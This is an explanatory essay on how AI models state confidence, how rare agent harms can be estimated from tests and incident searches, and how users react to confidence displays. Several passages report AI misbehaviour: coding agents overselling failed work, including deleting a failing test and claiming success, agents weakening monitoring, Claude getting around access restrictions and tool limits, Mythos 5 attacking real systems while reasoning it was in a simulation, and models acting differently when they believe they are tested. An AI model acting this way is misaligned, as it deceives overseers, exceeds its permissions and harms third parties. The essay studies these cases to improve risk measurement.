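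Models that reason before answering showed a similar gap in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set. However, their stated confidence was not clearly worse than their word probabilities. It distinguished right answers from wrong ones better in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare the two, probably because a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread over its whole chain of reasoning and hardly shows in the final answer letter. Asking these models how confident they are may therefore be the best method that needs little computation, even though their answer partly reflects something other than accuracy.

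None of the eight models is among the strongest of late 2026, and newer ones may do better. For models like those Kumaran tested, "90% sure" partly indicates that the model will keep its answer. That could help a developer predict when an agent will stop and ask for help, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know whether the answer is right.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers can train a model to state better probabilities if they choose the right reward. Rewarding only correct answers doesn't penalise overconfidence, and a guess always scores at least as well as "I don't know". A scoring rule fixes this by penalising the stated probability according to whether the answer was right. The Brier score, for example, penalises the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

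Suppose a model answers 70% of a group of similar questions correctly and states the same confidence for each one. The table shows its average penalty under the Brier score and under a simpler rule that uses the unsquared distance between the stated confidence and the outcome.

| Stated confidence | Squared distance | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
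| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A model scores best by stating the true probability, 70%, when the penalty is the squared distance between its stated probability and the outcome. If the penalty is the plain distance, the model scores best by stating 100%, so a penalty that looks reasonable can train a model to be overconfident.

If the squared penalty is the whole reward, a model can avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. To prevent this, a developer can give 1 point for a correct answer and then subtract the squared penalty. If the chance of being right is p and the model states it accurately, its average reward is p − p(1 − p), which is p². That comes to 0.49 for an answer with a 70% chance of being right, 0.16 for one with a 40% chance, and 0 for one that is certain to be wrong. The model now earns the highest average reward by giving the answer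 most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

This training needs an answer key, and the calibration may not carry over to subjects the key doesn't cover. If the graders miss some mistakes, the model also learns to predict what they will accept, which may include wrong answers.

### Predicting whether a task will fail

Evaluators could check an agent's predictions of failure as they would weather forecasts, by having it state a probability before each task and then grading the result against a test agreed in advance. But with a failure rate of 5%, an evaluator would need 4,000 graded tasks to see the 200 failures that Van Calster and colleagues suggest as a minimum.

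Long tasks also magnify small errors in confidence. If a task has 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, it completes all of them about 67% of the time. An agent that believed each step was 99% safe would predict 82%, so an error of one percentage point about each step becomes an error of 15 points about the task. Real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, and one mistake can cause others, so multiplying the step probabilities gives only a first estimate.

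Agents also give an informal estimate when they finish, usually by saying that the work is done. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the research organisation Transluce, examined how often such statements mislead. It covered about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public collection and some from Transluce's own staff. In one session, an agent removed a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported with a green tick that it had converted the tests.

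A language model assessed each session using a detailed set of rules and classified overselling as "severe" if it was blatant and persistent or had serious consequences. Agents severely oversold their work in 1.8% of the public sessions. Most sessions presumably go well, so the rate among failed sessions could be much higher. For example, if agents failed in 50 of every 1,000 sessions and presented 18 of those failures as successes, they would have misled users about more than a third of the failures. Zhang doesn't report the failure rate, and an agent can also oversell work that mostly succeeded, so the true share could be quite different. The 1.8% figure also excludes milder overselling.

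In Transluce's own sessions, the rate of severe overselling was only 0.1%. The two collections involved different users, tasks and models, and Zhang warns against using the data to compare models. A failure rate from similar tasks in their own workplace is probably more useful than either figure to someone deciding whether to check an agent's work, and certainly more useful than the green tick.

### Why harmful actions are different

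Serious harms are far too rare for a developer to collect 200 cases, and scoring rules don't help much either. If the true chance of harm is 0.1% and a model estimates 1%, it overstates the risk tenfold, but its average Brier penalty rises by only about 0.00008, so training would barely correct the error.

Harms also vary too much to count together. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups some recent cases involving its model Claude into four categories. Claude exploited a basic flaw in software to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access code, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool. A single probability of "harm" covering all four would depend mostly on how often the mildest happened.

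The measured rate of harm also depends heavily on the test. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for a model called Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs during routine monitoring. It also reports a rate of destructive actions of 18–25% in a test where evaluators wrote the beginning of the model's response. These figures cover different behaviours as well as different situations, and neither is the model's overall risk of harm. The monitoring rate is also per output. If an agent produced 200 outputs in one job, 0.01% per output would come to about 2% per job.

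A model's beliefs about a test can change how it behaves. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how OpenAI's agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models handled these situations worse in tests. Telling an agent only that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, and telling it something false about the purpose changed the rate in the opposite direction.

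So for these six models, the tests overstated the risk of bad decisions in real use. Other tests, or the same tests on other models, could understate it. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, a judge model inferred from Claude's internal activity that treating the situation as a test had influenced a substantive choice. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this changed Claude's behaviour. Without such an estimate, nobody can tell whether to adjust the audit results up or down.

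### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests and sees no harm. If the chance of harm in each test is p, the chance of seeing no harm in all of them is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so any higher rate would probably have produced at least one case. More generally, after n trials without an event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 3/n (the "rule of three").

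A rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 harmful events in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 tests without a harmful event aren't enough to show that. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about 3 million such tests.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, and that someone would notice every event. If the 3,000 tests were 100 small variations on each of 30 scenarios, and the model tended to react the same way to all variations of a scenario, the developer would have closer to 30 trials and an upper limit of about 10%. If the tests leave out the dangerous situation, no formula can correct for the omission. If monitors catch only half of the harmful actions, the limit doubles.

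Zhang's study also measured how often agents severely weakened the monitoring or review of their work without permission. The rate in Transluce's own 3,671 sessions was 0.0%, which could be zero or one case after rounding. Even if there were none, by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as about 0.08%, or 800 sessions in a million. The rate in the public sessions was 1.9%, so anyone who used Transluce's record to predict how agents behave elsewhere would have been very wrong.

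### How Anthropic describes the risk of catastrophe

Developers also assess the chance that their models will contribute to a catastrophe, for which there is no record of outcomes. Anthropic has repeatedly published such assessments and expresses its conclusions in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. In a February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low but not negligible". In another report, it rated the risk very low but higher than for earlier models.

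In August 2026 Anthropic raised its risk estimate from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Readers can tell from these labels that the estimated risk rose, but not whether it doubled or increased a hundredfold. They would need to know that to compare the risk with a decision threshold.

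Verbal probabilities become more of a problem when an argument combines them. The August assessment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), rests on a series of graded claims about misalignment, which means a model acting against the intentions of the people responsible for it. It calls severe misalignment of a pervasive and still unknown kind "very unlikely", and says catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Suppose one reader takes these phrases to mean a 1% chance of the misalignment and a 30% chance that mitigation fails, which multiply to 0.3%. A second reader who takes them to mean 15% and 45% gets nearly 7%, more than 20 times as much. Both readings are compatible with ordinary English. Defining each phrase as a range of probabilities would narrow the gap, though choosing the ranges would also require judgement.

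Outside reviewers can check whether the evidence supports a term such as "very low." In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." This means that "very low" was less well supported than it sounded, though it doesn't show that the risk is high.

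Reviews of this kind also have limits. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examines the August assessment. The reviewers describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

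### Looking for a base rate in the incidents

The incidents of 2026 show that Claude can take harmful actions against real systems, but it is difficult to turn them into a rate. In July, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. Anthropic found the three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In September, it reported a fourth case and a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found the same four cases and nothing else as severe.

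Three cases in 141,000 is 1 in 47,000, and four in 481 million is 1 in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, although the incidents are almost the same. The difference comes from the reference class. The smaller search covered cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. The larger one included training exercises, logs from agents working under other agents, and many tests unrelated to hacking. Neither group is comparable to the case of a customer who asks Claude to tidy a spreadsheet, or of one who gives it a hacking exercise with a faulty barrier.

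What a denominator includes can also be unclear. In a follow-up letter about the July incidents, the office of US Representative Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which time period, models and types of test its 141,006 runs covered.

Anthropic's later experiments came closer to measuring a conditional risk. The company simulated the worst incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public site used by programmers. In the simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models in about 30%. These rates apply only when a model is already in this kind of unusual situation. To estimate the risk in ordinary use, someone would have to multiply them by the chance of such a situation arising, which is much harder to measure. Anthropic is cautious about applying simulation results to the real world.

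The October report on unintended actions is useful for learning what kinds of mistakes to guard against. Anthropic presents it as a set of examples from testing and internal use, and judges that the cases it has identified so far had "minimal real-world impact". Readers can't get a base rate from these examples, because that would require a count of the cases in each category, a count of the occasions on which Claude could have done the same thing, and an estimate of how many cases the search missed. The examples also come from inside the company, where people use Claude differently than customers do.

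### What the model's own testimony adds

Because the records are so limited, asking the model whether it would do harm could help, but Kumaran's results give only limited support for relying on its answer. The confidence models stated did predict their own behaviour in the next stage. However, that behaviour was a choice about the same answer in a low-pressure setting, and a question in an interview is very different from a temptation to do harm 20 hours into a difficult task.

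The Mythos 5 incident shows that a model's own account can be misleading. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic largely accepted this explanation. By September the company had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on Claude's statements. When researchers edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more risk of real harm but kept attacking, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. It also admitted possible harm more readily when they told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

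A monitoring system that read the transcript would also have missed the incident, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise that the system was real when researchers showed them the results of the original copy's commands one at a time, without the earlier history. A second copy that hasn't seen the first one's justifications may therefore estimate risk better than the copy doing the work, though this is only one incident.

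A model's answer that it is safe is weak evidence, because a dangerous model would usually give the same answer. Suppose 1 model in 100 is dangerous, and that when asked whether they are dangerous, dangerous models answer "yes" 20% of the time and safe models 1% of the time. A "no" lowers the probability of danger only from 1% to about 0.8%, while a "yes" raises it to about 17%. These numbers are invented, but whenever dangerous models usually answer "no" and safe models rarely answer "yes", a "yes" is worth investigating even though a "no" provides little reassurance.

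A model can also usefully critique someone else's estimate. Anthropic's August risk report has a section for Claude's review of the risk assessment. Readers can check any gap Claude points out in the argument without having to trust Claude, but they learn very little if it simply agrees that the risk is low.

### From the number to the word

Models often express their confidence in ordinary phrases such as "probably" or "it's possible that". To test whether models use these phrases in the same sense as people, Duan and colleagues collected 115 of them from psychology studies, including Lichtenstein and Newman's, with an average of 336 human ratings for each. Their table runs from 0% for "impossible" through 50% for "toss-up" to 99% for "definite".

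Researchers asked models to answer questions using phrases that express how likely the answer is to be right, then converted the phrases into probabilities using a table of how people interpret them. In seven of eight combinations of model and question set, these probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the method worked better on one set of science questions than using word probabilities or repeated answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, it did worse than chance, so readers would have done better to ignore GPT-4o's more confident phrases than to trust them.

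Duan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to a difference in how models and people use words such as "possible". Models often use these words to express much less doubt than people infer from them. A user who reads "it's possible that the answer is 12" may therefore discard an answer that is usually right. Duan and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Ji and colleagues and a 2024 study by Yona and colleagues, which found that how decisive a model sounds often doesn't match its internal signs of uncertainty.

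A method called VOCAL estimates what probability each phrase conveys when a particular model uses it. If a model uses "likely" in 200 answers and 120 of them are right, then "likely" from that model means 60%, whatever people take it to mean. VOCAL estimates the values for all the phrases together and gives similar phrases similar values, so that those for rare phrases such as "faint chance" don't depend on a handful of answers. It performed about as well as methods that need several answers to each question, while using only one. However, the prompts gave the models a list of phrases to choose from, so the values may not hold for words that a model uses in conversation without such a list. The values also apply only to the model that supplied the answers, so a company that replaces its model would have to estimate them again.

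## What users do when an AI states its confidence

An AI's stated confidence can change how accurate its answer seems to users, whether they agree with it, whether they check it elsewhere, and whether they end up with the right answer. One of these can change without the others. A user may trust an answer less but still act on it, or may check it and still reach the wrong answer. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means acting on the AI's advice when it is good and not when it is bad.

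*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers if it expressed doubt with "I'm not sure, but...". The phrase "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective, so the benefit depended on small differences in wording. People also disagree about what a percentage means, so using one doesn't avoid this problem.

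### What people think the number means

For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly. All of them wanted to know how confident a chatbot was. Some thought a confidence percentage was the probability that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One took high confidence to mean that the AI had already "double-checked" the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

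If a chatbot makes ten claims about a medicine and says it is 85% confident, one user may think that 85 in 100 such answers are entirely correct. Another may think that about 85% of the claims in each answer are correct, which would mean nearly every answer contains one or two mistakes. Someone who thinks the AI has already checked its work may not look for mistakes. Eight interviews are too few to show how common each interpretation is. But even a perfectly calibrated percentage would mislead people who misunderstand what it measures.

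Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Most said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident. The share ranged from 79% for health advice to 59% for everyday questions such as recipes. About 95% said they verified some answers, but only 14 people said they always did. They mostly looked for more information online or reviewed the AI's sources. Although most wanted to know when a chatbot was not confident, asking it for a confidence rating was among the least common ways they checked answers.

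### Effects on trust and perceived accuracy

In an experiment in June 2025, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some people saw a correct answer and others an incorrect one. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw one of the following:

- a label of high or low confidence
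- the same label in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the answer's sources
- source icons and a sentence that sounded either sure or doubtful

People shown a high confidence rating put the answer's accuracy at 3.77 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.62 for those shown a low one, a difference of about 0.17 standard deviations. Whether the answer was correct made about as much difference (0.16). On average, people rated even the incorrect answers well above the midpoint, although one of those answers gave a maximum dose about three times the correct one.

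The format of the confidence indicator had little effect on trust. Initial trust was highest with simple labels and lowest with percentages, but the gap was only 0.13 standard deviations. Source icons also produced slightly more trust than percentages (0.16). These averages combine high and low confidence ratings, so they don't show which format is most useful. A good indicator should raise trust when confidence is high and lower it when confidence is low. The researchers found no significant difference between formats in how well they did this for perceived accuracy.

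Once everyone learned whether the answer was correct, the differences between formats disappeared. People who learned that it was correct trusted the chatbot 1.94 standard deviations more than those who learned that it was wrong. This is partly expected, since people don't need a confidence rating to judge an answer once they know whether it is correct. But a chatbot that stated low confidence in a wrong answer deserves more trust in future than one that stated high confidence. Trust fell slightly further among people who had seen a high rating, by 0.57 points compared with 0.41, though this may only mean that they had started with more trust.

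Some interviewees predicted a stronger reaction. One said he would be "very mad" about a wrong answer given with high confidence and would probably not use AI again. This would be an extreme form of algorithm aversion. The experiment can't show whether people would stop using a chatbot, because nobody in it had to use one.

Warren and colleagues found no significant difference between topics in the effect of a high confidence rating compared with a low one, although they suggest that ratings had less influence on medical answers. That would be worrying, because people most want the ratings for medical questions.

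### Agreeing with the AI and checking its answers

Villavicencio and colleagues measured what people did as well as what they thought. They gave 192 Americans, nearly all with degrees and none in medical jobs, eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Each question came with a prepared answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

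One group saw no information about uncertainty. A second saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that divided the answer into a central claim and arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth saw red shading on the words to which the model had assigned the lowest probability.

| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
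|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score for the answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| A score for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shading on words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Shading the uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often, although it was meant to draw attention to possible mistakes. Agreement rose from about 83% to 89% when the AI was right and from about 52% to 57% when it was wrong. Because half of the AI's answers were wrong, the gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancelled out. Perhaps people found the unshaded words reassuring. Word probabilities also partly reflect phrasing, so a false claim in standard wording may get no shading.

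The scores for each step had a different effect. People who saw them clicked on links for about 32% of questions, compared with 56% without any uncertainty information, and they also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues report some of these rates inconsistently, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. They suggest that participants treated the scores as a substitute for checking elsewhere. But this group also saw the AI's reasoning as a diagram, which may have made searching seem unnecessary even without the scores.

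A single confidence score lowered people's confidence in their own answers without significantly changing how often they agreed with the AI or checked its answers. Some did use the score as intended, including one participant who said that when it was around 50%, "I had to really dig" to check the answer.

None of the displays significantly changed the share of correct answers, for at least two possible reasons. The researchers deliberately left the scores uncalibrated to match real systems, and some participants noticed that high certainty didn't always mean a good answer. The questions were also hard enough that checking didn't always help. One participant reported verifying the answers carefully and being very confident in the result, but got only half right.

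### Percentages and explanations

Users can examine an AI's explanation of its answer, whereas a percentage only indicates how much to doubt the answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on visual puzzles and on logic questions from the American law school admission test. Each student answered ten questions, and the AI was right on six of them. The table gives the results for two groups of 20 students. One group saw the AI's answer with its probability for each option, and the other saw the answer with an explanation written by a language model.

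| | Puzzles, probabilities | Puzzles, explanation | Logic, probabilities | Logic, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the AI was right | 75.8% | 84.2% | 55.0% | 89.2% |
| Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | 37.5% | 16.2% | 35.0% | 47.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 60.5% | 57.0% | 47.0% | 72.5% |

On the puzzles, students shown probabilities recovered from 30 of the 80 wrong answers they saw, and students shown explanations recovered from 13 of 80. This is only weak evidence that fluent explanations hide mistakes, because the differences in recovery among the four groups with AI help were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). The two groups also got their answers from different AI systems, so one system's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

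The explanations helped on the logic questions. Students who saw them were the only group to beat the AI's own score of 60%, and they did significantly better than students who saw probabilities, a human expert's explanation, or the AI's answer alone. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people can compare a written argument with a written question more easily than with a pattern of shapes. The AI's probabilities were also less useful on these questions because they were often very high even when the answer was wrong. Even with explanations, the students failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

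The puzzle results also suggest that people don't make full use of a probability. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the answers would have been under a simple rule that accepted the AI's answer when its top probability was far enough above the second, and otherwise kept the student's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with the students' 60.5%. This was calculated afterwards from the same students' answers, so the rule might do less well with new students.

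In another of their studies, 27 students answered each puzzle before seeing any AI help, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after the answer but rose after the explanation.

More persuasive writing doesn't seem to solve this problem. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations from a language model led people to rely more on an AI's predictions without meaningfully improving average accuracy. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Fewer people outperformed the AI when the explanation was persuasive than when it was neutral or absent.

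In conversation, people may also find it harder to tell true claims from false ones when an AI makes them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared human and AI advisers who tried to persuade participants. The advantage of telling the truth was clearest for the human advisers. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the humans', and participants rated the AI more likeable and reliable. But the advisers differed in many ways at once, so the comparison can't show that the AI's style made its false claims more convincing.

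### Why calibrated confidence can still mislead

If an AI's confidence is calibrated, the cost-loss rule gives the best average result for anyone who uses only the stated number. Most users also have their own impression of the answer, which can be difficult to combine with that number. Suppose a model has translated 200 clauses of a contract, and a lawyer must decide which to check. A check costs 1 and an uncaught mistake costs 3, so a clause is worth checking if its risk of a mistake is above 33%. The model's stated risk is 20% for half of the clauses and 40% for the rest.

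| Model's stated risk | Lawyer's impression | Clauses | Mistakes | Actual risk | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Comfortable | 60 | 0 | 0% | Don't check |
| 20% | Uneasy | 40 | 20 | 50% | Check |
| 40% | Comfortable | 40 | 28 | 70% | Check |
| 40% | Uneasy | 60 | 12 | 20% | Don't check |

The model is calibrated, with 20 mistakes in the first hundred clauses and 40 in the second. The lawyer's impression is also slightly informative, since 32% of the clauses that make her uneasy contain mistakes, compared with 28% of the others. When only one of them doubts a clause, that one has often noticed a real mistake, but when both do, the cause is usually an uncommon but correct phrase.

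To get the best result, the lawyer would have to check a worrying clause when the model puts its risk at 20% but skip an equally worrying one when the model puts it at 40%. That wouldn't be sensible without a detailed record of past cases. The total cost is 160 if she ignores her own impression and checks every clause rated 40%, 140 if she checks every clause that worries her or is rated 40%, and 116 if she makes the best choices.

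Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that cases like this exist even when the AI is perfectly calibrated and the user's own confidence tends to rise with the true probability. These cases lack a property they call alignment. Here, alignment would mean that if the model and the lawyer both rate one clause as at least as risky as another, the first is at least as likely to contain a mistake. With perfect alignment, some rule that responds consistently to both ratings gives the best possible result. With imperfect alignment, the loss from using the best such rule is at most proportional to the degree of misalignment.

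One way to achieve alignment is to ask for the user's impression first, then calibrate the AI's numbers separately for each level of user confidence. In this example, the model would output a risk of 0% or 70% for clauses the lawyer was comfortable with, and 50% or 20% for clauses that made her uneasy. She could then follow the model's number and pay 116. But this requires records of past answers for each of her confidence levels, and she has to form a view before she sees the number.

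Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for the same pattern in existing data on 471 people who judged paintings, sarcastic comments, photographs of cities and people's incomes with AI help. On average, people shifted towards the AI's number whatever their initial confidence, as the theory assumes. Their judgements improved after AI advice in all four tasks, but people outperformed the AI alone only on the photographs of cities, where alignment was best. This is weak evidence that alignment was the reason, because there were only four tasks and they were very different.

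### A card game with adjustable alignment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) ran a more direct test in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, recruiting 703 people to play a card game. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile would be red or black. The player then saw the AI's estimate of the probability that the card was red and could change the guess. A correct final guess earned 12 pence, and a wrong one lost 12 pence.

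The AI's probabilities were calibrated, but the researchers controlled how well they matched the players' impressions by choosing which cards to show. For example, the AI might give 62% for two piles, one slightly more than 62% red and the other slightly less. In the worst-aligned group, the cards shown overstated the share of red in the less red pile and understated it in the redder one. A second group saw cards skewed the opposite way, and a third saw unbiased samples.

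When a player's first guess was not the pile's majority colour, players in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to it than those in the worst-aligned group. The AI was the same in all three groups, so calibration alone didn't determine how much it helped. However, many players in the worst-aligned group had seen strong evidence for the wrong colour, which probably made them harder to correct, whatever confidence the AI stated.

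The theory also leaves most of this difference unexplained. The researchers calculated that the best consistent way of combining the player's confidence with the AI's would have been almost equally accurate in every group. Most of the gap must come from how people actually used the numbers, perhaps because a well-aligned AI is easier to use well.

A fourth group saw the same misleading cards as the worst-aligned group, but the AI adjusted its probability to each player's stated confidence. Of the 703 recruits, 302 had played earlier rounds solely to supply data for this adjustment. It cut the largest misalignment from 20 percentage points to 12, but players chose the majority colour only about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for an improvement was strong among players whose first guess was right and weak among those whose first guess was wrong. The adjustment might help more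 with more data, but its benefit here was small even though the game was designed to suit it.

### Users pick up the AI's confidence

A user's impression is most useful when it draws on something the AI has missed. Users' confidence in their impressions also affects whether they accept advice. When the AI contradicted students' first answers to Cohen and colleagues' puzzles, 82% of the least confident students switched to its answer, compared with 36% of the most confident. Working with an AI may therefore change which advice people accept if it changes how confident they are in their own judgement.

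*As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 270 Americans guessed whether other people earned more than $50,000 a year. They answered 40 questions alone, then 40 with an AI that stated its confidence, then 40 more alone. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its confidence averaged 80%. Participants working alone were right about 64% of the time.

Participants' average confidence in their own first answers moved 0.42 standard deviations closer to the AI's while they worked with it, and most of this change (0.30) remained after the AI was removed. Their accuracy didn't improve. About three-quarters of them were already overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards the AI's 80% confidence made their calibration worse. At the start, more accurate people tended to be slightly more confident, but this link was no longer detectable in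 the later stages.

Everyone in the experiment saw the AI's confidence, so there was no comparison group to show how confidence would have changed with practice alone. Li and colleagues point out that some people who started above the AI's level became less confident, which a general boost from having help wouldn't explain. But people whose confidence starts unusually high or low tend to move back towards the middle anyway.

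Half of the participants learned after each question whether they had been right. This feedback made their confidence drift less toward the AI's, and in the last stage it was no longer significantly closer than at the start. Someone who asks a chatbot about a legal or medical problem may never get such feedback, or get it only months later.

The drift could also undermine attempts to fit the AI's confidence to the user's. If the lawyer in the earlier example became comfortable whenever the model gave a low risk, she would lose the unease she had felt about 20 of its mistakes. Li and colleagues used a conventional classifier that gave only percentages, so people may respond differently to a chatbot that states its confidence in conversation.

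### From a single session to daily use

These experiments were short. Warren and colleagues' experiment took about six minutes on average, Villavicencio and colleagues' took about 24, and Li and colleagues planned for 30. People who use one assistant every day have had far more time to learn when it is reliable, or to stop thinking about whether it is reliable.

The prepared answers let researchers show everyone the same mistakes, so the displays could be compared fairly. But 40% or 50% of the answers were wrong, which is unusually high and can change which display looks best. If the AI in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment had been right 90% of the time, and people had agreed with its right and wrong answers as often as they did in the experiment, accuracy would have been about 84% with shaded words and 79% with no uncertainty information. The shading would have looked helpful, but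 only because it made people agree more often with an AI that was usually right. People would probably also check less if they rarely found a mistake.

A bonus for correct answers gives participants a reason to think, but a wrong answer in an experiment can't harm them as a wrong drug dose could. Villavicencio and colleagues' participants also had links and a search panel in front of them, and some may have used these because they thought the researchers expected it. Daily users have to interrupt what they are doing to check an answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which displays increase or reduce checking than of how much people check in everyday use.

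Many of the answers in these experiments came from GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are far behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, and the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, so people probably won't catch errors at the same rates. But people could easily remain unsure what "85% confident" means, because improving a model doesn't by itself make the number clearer.

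Repeated use could help people learn how far to rely on an assistant's stated confidence. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) analyses how hard this is when the user learns the right choice after every decision. If the user has 3 levels of confidence and the AI can state 100 different percentages, there are 300 combinations, and without human-alignment each may need its own rule. With perfect alignment, the user needs only one cut-off for each of the 3 levels, such as "when I'm unsure, accept the AI's answer if it is at least 70% confident".

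Suppose there are H levels of user confidence, B levels of AI confidence and T decisions. Without alignment, the total loss from learning can be at least proportional to √(H × B × T) for any learner. With perfect alignment, a simple method keeps it to roughly √(H × T × log T), which doesn't depend on B. These results describe what an ideal learner could achieve, and a busy person who hears about few of the AI's mistakes will learn more slowly.

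*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found that a record of helpful advice made AI advisers more persuasive but did not do the same for human advisers. Someone who gets good help from an AI every day with recipes and emails may therefore trust it too much on a question about tax.

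## How an AI system should present its own risks

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave, including how honest a model should be about its own limits. OpenAI's post *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) introduces the current version of the company's document, the Model Spec, which has honesty and transparency as one of its five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that this means the model should be truthful about what it knows, does and is uncertain about.

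Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by the commentator Mowshowitz, lists "calibrated" among the constitution's standards of honesty and quotes its reason, which is that people need to be able to trust what AIs say about themselves and about the world. A model could meet either company's standard without stating a percentage. For example, it could be calibrated in words if the answers it called "likely" were right about as often as readers expected.

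OpenAI has more specific rules for agents. In September 2025, it added a principle that agents should minimise and disclose irreversible actions and prefer reversible ones (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that users originally could not override the rule on side effects but have been able to since October 2026. He regrets the change, though according to the AI model he consulted, it made no practical difference. Switching off the warnings is reasonable if the user's own files are at risk, but if the files belong to customers, the customers would suffer the loss rather than the user.

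Another OpenAI rule is that models should treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a test, unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise. This rule also matters for risk estimates, because an agent that sees a 3% chance of destroying data, but thinks there is an even chance that it is in a simulation, might report 1.5%. Anthropic's Mythos 5 showed the danger of that discount when it attacked real systems while writing that it was in a simulation.

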